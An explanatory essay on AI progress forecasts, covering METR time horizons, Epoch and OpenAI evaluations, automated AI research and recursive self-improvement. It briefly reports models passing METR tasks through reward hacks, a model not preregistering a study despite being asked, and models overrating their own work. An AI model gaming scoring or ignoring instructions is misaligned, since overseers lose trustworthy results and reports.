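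A few people think AI has already crossed the threshold, or nearly has. According to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He pointed out that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

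### How far current models fall short

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and published the results on 17 November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch graded the output by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

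On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This bias makes the other problems harder to fix, because an organisation can't rely on the model to write several drafts and choose the best one.

Fable's average of 82% does not mean that it could do four-fifths of the jobs at Epoch, because a report that is most of the way to publishable still needs someone who can see what is wrong with it. However, Epoch is one research organisation, and much of its work requires originality and judgement. The same models might already be good enough for an employer with more routine work or lower standards.

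*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), from researchers at Google, tests much more basic abilities, using 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers built these from questions that some model had already got wrong, and gave them to 18 models. On a single try, the five best models answered 96–98% correctly. They averaged 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question.

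The drop shows that many of the errors fall on different questions from one try to the next. If a model failed the same 3% of questions every time, repeating the questions would not change its score. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get all five tries right about 86% of the time, since 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86. An employer can plan around a fixed weakness, for example by never giving the AI a certain type of form, but scattered errors are harder to plan around because someone has to check everything.

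The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on other easy questions, since its questions are based on known failures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text. These errors will therefore affect a job that involves reading diagrams or watching a screen more than one that consists of correspondence.

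Professional tests show a similar gap between being able to do a task and doing it dependably. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models find and combine figures from real spreadsheets and reports, such as those needed to work out what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Average accuracy alone would not show this consistency. The model's average could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the other questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them wrong only once.

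Which model comes closest to an expert also depends on the job, even among models released in the same month. Fable was far ahead on Epoch's tasks. IBTimes UK describes a legal benchmark whose main measure gives a submission zero for a single material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable on that benchmark, at about a sixth of the cost.

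### Whether the average skill or the weakest one decides

Forecasters once expected AI's abilities to be more even than this. When Patel first interviewed Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, he asked whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark. In the 2026 interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel conceded that Sanderson had been right, and asked whether AI could solve a Millennium Prize Problem and still be unable to automate many human tasks. By December 2026 the answer is clearly yes. AI has proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but the models in Epoch's test could not reliably identify the most important result in a report.

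Mollick asked Fable to find an open question in entrepreneurship research, locate the data and write a paper. The paper estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its registration fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same proportion when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the design was clever and, on a first read, better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Fable also didn't preregister the study, though he had asked it to.

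In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

Training probably explains part of the pattern. Developers can reward a model automatically for a correct proof or a working program, but no program can check whether a paper should have been 30 pages long. One of the main disagreements behind the forecasts is how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. In February, Amodei said the difficulty of verifying some work was a reason the country of geniuses might not arrive soon. But he already saw plenty of carry-over, and thought that even without it AI would do everything that can be verified. Epoch's results suggest that the carry-over is incomplete, although they cannot show whether it is growing.

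Whether one weak skill prevents AI from replacing a worker depends on how the job's tasks fit together. In a hypothetical job with ten tasks, all ten have to go right for the result to be usable, and errors on different tasks are independent. A person succeeds at each task 95% of the time, while an AI succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them and 60% of the time at the tenth.

| Who does the work | Average success per task | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
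|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% |
| AI | 95.1% | 0.99⁹ × 0.60 ≈ 55% |
| AI for nine tasks, person for the tenth | 98.6% | 0.99⁹ × 0.95 ≈ 87% |

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and an AI is slightly better than a person at them on average but worse at the job as a whole because it is weak at the tenth. An employer who had to choose between them would keep the person, but one who can divide the work does best by giving the AI nine tasks and having the person do the tenth for several jobs at once. The employer can't do without people entirely until the AI can do the tenth task well enough. Until then, the number of people needed depends more on the AI's skill at the other nine.

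Definitions of human-level AI differ in how much they allow for weak skills. HLMI covers every task, so an AI doesn't meet it until its weakest skill is good enough. TED-AI's "virtually all" is close to that strict, while OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" allows for large gaps. This difference alone could put two forecasts years apart, even if both forecasters expected exactly the same AI.

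Mollick asked Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about planned park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick stopped before launch. He doubted that Fable could run the business by itself, but suspected that a few hours of human work a week would be enough to make a real attempt. In that case, the AI would replace most of the hours in the job without eliminating it.

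Checking can use up much of the time saved. Mollick spent less than an hour on the research paper, but nobody has fully checked its 182 pages, which would take far longer. An employer choosing between an AI and a person therefore needs to compare the cost of the work, the cost of checking it, and the expected damage from errors that get through. A cheaper model reduces only the first of these.

Companies deal with people's uneven skills by putting them in teams, and they can try the same with models. Mollick had GPT-6 Pro, an OpenAI model, peer-review the paper, and it twice found issues that Fable, another company's model, had missed and needed to resolve. But the revisions made the writing more convoluted, and neither model shortened it. A team of models can cover for a weakness only if at least one member doesn't have it, and models trained by similar methods seem likely to share many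 weaknesses.

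## Thresholds defined by the length of task a model can finish

A forecaster can avoid some of the argument over who counts as an expert by asking how long a task an AI can finish. OpenAI set itself a goal partly in these terms. Its *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition gives a length but no success rate, so an AI that finishes one such task in ten could qualify as well as one that finishes nine in ten, although a research team would use them very differently. METR's time horizon always pairs a length with a success rate.

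### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), the first set ranged from spotting a suspicious file, which takes a few seconds, to optimising code for graphics chips, which takes eight hours. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR records the task as two hours long. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look a little shorter than they are. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

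Next, METR connects a model to tools and runs it six times on every task, about a thousand runs in all. A program scores the results. METR then searches for "reward hacks", runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring without doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. One way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

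Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If *k* is 1 and the 50% horizon is 27 hours, the model would have an 80% chance on a task that takes a person just under 7 hours, and about a 14% chance on one that takes a working month.

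A model's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can keep running, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a manager could split them among a thousand people. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

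### The update of November 2026

By early 2026, the test was becoming too easy to measure the best models well. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) had already enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

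That was still too few to measure the strongest models precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the current pace. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

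METR therefore built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the results. The 50% horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

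The lengths of the new tasks are also uncertain. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR estimated that the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. Timing people on tasks this long is slow and expensive. Two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would need 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of one specialist's working time. As METR estimates more of the task lengths instead of measuring them, a figure such as 27 hours depends more on its judgement.

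The update also covered work that no program can score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year ago. METR evidently sets this bar lower than usefulness. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so nobody can yet give a doubling time for judgement to compare with the 3.6 months.

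Nathan Witkin objects to the whole method in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that it relies on unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of people. METR had itself listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score all of them, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and a mistake has severe consequences in few of them. Witkin concludes that the graph "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because although these problems make it hard to say what a 27-hour horizon means for office work, they can't easily explain why the horizon has risen from about an hour in March 2025.

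### How soon a month or a year

Forecasters often extend the trend to a target length. The calculation needs only the current horizon, the target and the doubling time:

months until target = log₂(target / current horizon) × doubling time

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, METR's new doubling time and its original one of seven months give these dates:

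| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9–10 months, around September 2027 | 18 months, around June 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months, autumn 2028 | 43 months, mid-2030 |

The choice of rate moves the first date by about nine months and the second by almost two years. An error in the starting point matters less. If today's true horizon were 13.5 hours, each target would take one more doubling, or 3.6 months at the faster pace.

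In March 2025, METR extrapolated that models would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working month between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae reported. Task horizons have since grown so much that even the slower growth rate now gives a date before that range.

The reasons for the faster pace therefore matter a lot. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by 10. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, had already put growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing. The reasoning is presumably that a company can quickly increase a small part of its budget, but a large part can grow only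 about as fast as the whole. METR's November figure is still about 10 times a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then.

The faster pace may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The dates in the table are therefore for month-long and year-long software tasks with a clear test of success, which are a small part of the work people do.

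### Which length is supposed to matter

Forecasters set the threshold at a month or more largely because research projects take that long. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* discusses agents that could match human researchers on challenging projects lasting months. Such agents could automate AI research, which some economic models predict would compress many years of progress into months. Long projects also require work that two-hour tasks mostly don't, such as choosing an approach, realising after a week that it has failed, and starting again with what was learned.

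A month-long task on METR's scale is easier than it sounds, though, because METR times contractors who come to each task with little background. It compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the project could finish much sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time. In that case, a 167-hour task on METR's scale would take an experienced team member about two days. To do a month of that person's work, an AI would need a horizon of up to 1,670 hours, which is closer to the working year in the table than to the working month.

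The AI Futures Project raised the deeper problem that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. A company keeps its engineers as long as they do some important work better than the AI. If the AI could handle any project of up to a year, but people were still better at maintaining a large program over five years, the company would keep engineers for the longer work. If the AI were as good as people at projects of every length, its horizon would have no upper limit, so no particular number would mark the change. But an AI with a much shorter horizon might be enough if the company could divide its long projects into short, well-specified pieces.

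A horizon that doubles at a steady rate is finite on every future date. If full automation requires an unlimited horizon, the doublings have to keep getting faster, and the forecast date depends on how much faster. People disagree strongly about this, and past data can't settle it. METR found that steady doubling fitted the results for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but the two curves can look alike until shortly before that date. The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

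METR has tried measuring cost instead of task length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person get equal results for their money. Below that budget, the AI is the better value. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

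Stronger models have since replaced all six, and the contest covers only one kind of problem. But the result shows how an AI can beat people on small tasks and still lose to them on large ones. People keep finding improvements as the budget grows, while the AI stops producing good ideas. An Automated Coder would have to beat people at every budget the company cares about.

### Naam's objection

On the day METR published its update, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google had recently published their agents' success rates on tasks of various lengths that their staff had given them. From these figures, Naam calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous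 or impossible requests and faulty tools.

Naam compared these lengths with estimates of METR's 80% horizon, derived from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The estimates were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI, which implies they were roughly 6 and 9 hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

A constant gap wouldn't change long-run forecasts much. Naam concedes that even a 100-fold gap is only about 7 doublings, which take two years at METR's current pace. Slower growth is the more serious objection. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continues, the gap will widen, and the dates in the table above will be a poor guide to when AI can do a month of real research.

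Naam used almost no data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures. Anthropic also made METR withhold most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in studying the company. OpenAI's data therefore provide the best available test.

### What OpenAI's agents finish on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November, subtitled "The jagged frontier", reports how often agents succeeded on their own at tasks that OpenAI's research staff had delegated to them. The tasks are grouped by how long they would have taken a person. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

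METR's kind of curve can turn these rates into rough time horizons. If about 2.8 hours represents the shorter group and 5.7 hours the longer one, each month's two success rates are enough to fix *h* and *k*:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes | About 5 months |
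| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | About 19 months |

The 50% horizons lie just outside the range of the data, so they are fairly reliable. The 80% horizons require a long extrapolation to much shorter tasks, but the October figure matches Naam's.

Naam is right about the level at either success rate, although the gap is much smaller at 50%. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours and 15 minutes. Most of that could come from the difference between METR's newcomers and staff who know the project, if that difference is as large as tenfold. If so, METR and OpenAI are measuring similar ability against different people's working times, and a forecaster could add a delay of about 13 months, because a factor of 12 is about 3.6 doublings at METR's pace.

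The measured growth rate depends on the success rate required. OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's latest figure but faster than its original seven months. OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly moved. If the 50% trend continued, OpenAI's horizon would reach a working month in about 31 months, in the spring of 2029, compared with September 2027 on METR's tasks. At 80%, the same calculation gives a date more than a decade away. OpenAI's trends are drawn from two months of data, which is too little to plan around, but a forecast of "month-long tasks" needs to say how often the AI must succeed and on whose tasks.

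The best reply to Naam is that this 80% figure reflects more than the agents' ability. Every task in METR's tests is clear and possible, but some office requests fail because the person asked for the wrong thing or a tool was broken. If one request in ten is bound to fail for such reasons, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Such failures could hold down success on short tasks even while agents get much better at long ones, which is roughly the pattern in OpenAI's data. Naam tries to adjust for this and reports that the conclusions barely change. But the size of the adjustment is uncertain, and employers have little reason to care why one task in five fails.

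OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement could come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Such changes could distort the trend in either direction. The success rate would rise if researchers learned what agents are good at and delegated more of those tasks, but it would fall if they came to trust agents with harder tasks of the same length. METR avoids this problem by choosing the tasks itself.

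Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI's report, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Share that agents completed on their own |
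|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

Programming's place near the bottom is surprising, since METR's tasks are mostly software and models do very well on them. Task length may be part of the reason, if researchers delegate short monitoring jobs and long coding jobs. Context is probably another part, because code that runs finished models has to fit a large private system, and a program can pass its tests but still be unsuitable for that system. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A single time horizon for "research" would average over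 all these differences, and the slowest kind of work could hold up a project even if agents did the rest.

Agents can be useful even when people have to step in. OpenAI reported in September that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. A researcher who can spot a failure quickly may be willing to delegate a task with a 46% chance of success, especially when several agents can work at once. By October, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost about $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Infobae reports that in one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model.

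People still supplied most of the important ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that staff working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some staff working on the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

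OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These questions resemble the forced choice that defines an Automated Coder, which the company would have to be willing to keep even if it meant giving up all of its software engineers.

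## AI that can take over AI research, and why forecasters put it first

Forecasters who expect large effects within a few years mostly expect them to begin inside the AI companies. If AI could do the companies' own research, each model would help build the next, and abilities that look decades away could arrive much sooner. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a loop in which a company hands much of its coding and many of its experiments to its AI, so a stronger model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner still. Each round also leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build another.

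AI could take over AI research before any customer changed how they work, and without robots, so forecasters usually place this threshold ahead of those for jobs or economic growth. The AI Futures Project splits it into two milestones, one for writing code and one for research as a whole.

### Writing code and research taste

Both milestones are defined by a hypothetical choice between human workers and AI. The leading AI company has an Automated Coder (AC) if it would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is one that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR therefore has to do all of a researcher's work, not only the coding, and beat the best researchers anywhere, while an AC only has to beat the engineers the company already employs.

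Each definition compares whole workforces, so the number of copies matters. Thousands of fast agents could qualify as an AC even if each was a worse engineer than the person it replaced. People could also remain useful after either milestone, since a company with a SAR would presumably keep any researcher who still had good ideas.

Large numbers of agents help less with research, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments they can run. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and 5 of them lead to an improvement. An AC might write the code for all 100 in an afternoon, but the chips would still run only 100 a month. If the company chose its experiments better, so that 10 led to an improvement, it would progress twice as fast on the same chips. Forecasters call this skill research taste. It also includes judging what the results mean, since a researcher who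 mistakes a lucky result for a real one can waste months building on it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that many people see taste as the main limit on automated research.

An AI that codes perfectly but lacks research taste would speed up research only to a limited extent. If researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, an AI that did this instantly would still leave the other 60%, so projects would go about 1.7 times as fast.

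AI has advanced further in coding than in research taste, largely because programs can check code. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, rather than the 4 times or so its author had expected. On random tasks from inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. These estimates imply that AI can handle projects 40 to 60 times longer when checking is easy than in the ordinary work of an AI company. An AC could therefore arrive well before a SAR.

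In August, Lifland and colleagues published a simple way to forecast when an AC will arrive. They take the coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers, subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 is no help, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is for an AC in May 2028.

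This date depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. With that value, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The results from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, are probably too high.

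### The argument for treating a SAR as decisive

An AI that met the definition of a SAR would not necessarily change much outside its company. Forecasters who expect it to set off an intelligence explosion rely on four premises:

- AI can do the research, including the parts that need taste.
- More research labour speeds up progress even though computing power is limited.
- Each gain speeds up research by more than new ideas get harder to find.
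- The resulting AI is better in every other field too.

### Whether AI can do all of the research

Patel's confidence that AI can do the research comes largely from its rapid progress in mathematics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his summary that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that models are best at, because persistence helps in both and both have many easy improvements left to find.

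AI learned mathematics quickly because a program can check a proof, and Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research also has good automatic checks. His example is pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure the model's errors on text it has never seen, and reducing those errors is the whole purpose of the stage. He suggests measuring more general ability by testing how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

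Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that defining the measure is most of the work. Turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't game takes data and test environments, and mistakes are hard to fix later. Patel replies that intelligence is general, so a real advance shows up on many measures at once. Checking many measures would help a company spot an improvement that only games one score, but it would help less in deciding which idea to try next or in training an AI to know when a paper has become too long.

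The evidence on research taste is mixed. Thompson, in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, describes a study in which Anthropic asked Claude for an alternative in situations where a researcher had made a mistake. Claude's ability to suggest a better direction than the researcher's roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026. If that trend continued, Anthropic's best models would consistently make better research decisions than the smartest people within two years. But the study tested Claude against mistakes, which are easier to improve on than a good researcher's best decisions.

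Thompson also cites an international team of scientists who found in July that agents "lacked the judgement to identify when a problem was adequately solved" and failed to back out of unpromising approaches. The team repeated the work in September with newer models and got similar results. Two months is too short to show that taste has stalled, but the finding fits OpenAI staff's report that people supplied the key ideas for GPT-6 Astra. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR likewise found that people still controlled Anthropic's research, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

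Models can already do much of the coding in AI research and some of the analysis. Evidence that they can choose research directions as well as a good researcher remains weak, and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to choose them better than the best human researchers.

### Whether more labour helps when chips are scarce

AI research takes both labour and computing power, and automated researchers add only labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour it takes to make up for the lack of extra computing power. She works backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled.

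A model's overall capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much AI contributes to it.

Finding better algorithms, in turn, takes both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

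research speed = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, doubling research speed takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs even more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's final estimate is that AI gives Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 10, though she considers this very uncertain. Staff told METR that the best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive.

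An uplift of 10 helps more than having ten times the staff, because large teams lose much of their effort to coordination. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world.

The result depends on how much labour matters relative to chips. Tripling research speed would take about 5 times the labour if labour counted for two-thirds of research speed instead of half, and 27 times the labour if it counted for one-third.

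A deeper problem with the formula is its assumption that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, when experiments may set a hard limit. If half the time in every project went on waiting for experiments that nobody could shorten, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the speed of research. Naam adds that intelligence has diminishing returns in research, so accelerating progress would take exponentially more computing power and money.

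The usual reply is that researchers can learn more from the chips they have. They can test ideas on smaller models, stop failing runs early and catch bugs before an experiment starts. An AI that was better at choosing experiments would waste fewer of them, which has the same effect as having more chips. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz notes that the company redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. A company that has no serious bottleneck with 10 times the labour could also run into one with 100 times.

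In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast. He doesn't think anyone knows how fast research goes when a company has far more talent than computing power. Self-improvement "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". Past data can't settle this because no company has ever been in that position.

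Before this year's evidence, forecasters doubted that capable AI researchers would be enough for a large speed-up. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The median probability they gave to a threefold acceleration in progress was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Both groups thought companies were unlikely to add chips much faster, and expected most of any acceleration to come from improvements after a model's main training. Since then, Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled with people still directing the research, which suggests those probabilities were too low.

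### Whether progress compounds

Suppose a company makes what used to be two years of progress in 12 months, roughly what METR found at Anthropic. Its stronger AI then makes the next two years' worth in 6 months, and the next in 3. If every stage takes half as long as the one before, the total is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

The company would make six years' worth of progress in 21 months and ten years' worth in just over 23 months. Taken literally, this trend would produce unlimited progress within two years.

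The total is finite because every stage takes the same fraction of the time of the one before, and that fraction is less than 1. If the first stage takes 12 months and the fraction is *q*, the total is 12 / (1 − *q*) months. A fraction of 0.5 gives 24 months, but 0.8 gives 60 and 0.9 gives 120. The fraction depends on whether research speeds up faster than ideas get harder to find:

*q* = growth in the work each stage needs / growth in research speed

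For example, if each stage triples research speed while the next stage needs 1.5 times as much work, *q* is 0.5. If the work also triples, *q* is 1 and every stage takes 12 months. If the work quadruples, the next stage takes 16 months, and progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better. Scarce chips make a low *q* harder to achieve. Under Cotra's formula, tripling research speed at every stage on the same chips would take 9 times the original labour, then 81, then 729.

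The speed-ups could also shrink gradually. The table compares several patterns that all start with two years' worth of progress in 12 months.

| Months for each further two years' worth of progress | Total time if the pattern continued forever | Progress after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … (each half the last) | 24 months | Unlimited on paper |
| 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 … (each 20% shorter) | 60 months | About 4.6 years' worth |
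| 12, 6, 4, 3 … (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 …) | No limit | About 7.3 years' worth |
| 12, 12, 12, 12 … | No limit | 4 years' worth |
| 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 … (each 25% longer) | No limit | 3.6 years' worth |

If successive stages take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, progress keeps getting faster but never becomes unlimited, because each speed-up is smaller than the last. After two years, this pattern is still well ahead of one in which each stage is 20% shorter than the one before, even though the stages in that second pattern add up to a finite total time. For the next few years, then, the size of the first few speed-ups matters more than whether the total time is finite.

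No company could keep halving the length of each stage indefinitely, because training a model takes time and computing power is limited. But even if no stage could take less than 3 months, the company would make six years' worth of progress in 21 months and then continue at eight years' worth per year. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their own forecasting model to account for the training a company needs before it can benefit from better software, which lowered its estimated chance of very fast takeoffs.

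The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt that progress will compound like this. Noahpinion reports that they found AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They concluded from an economic model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

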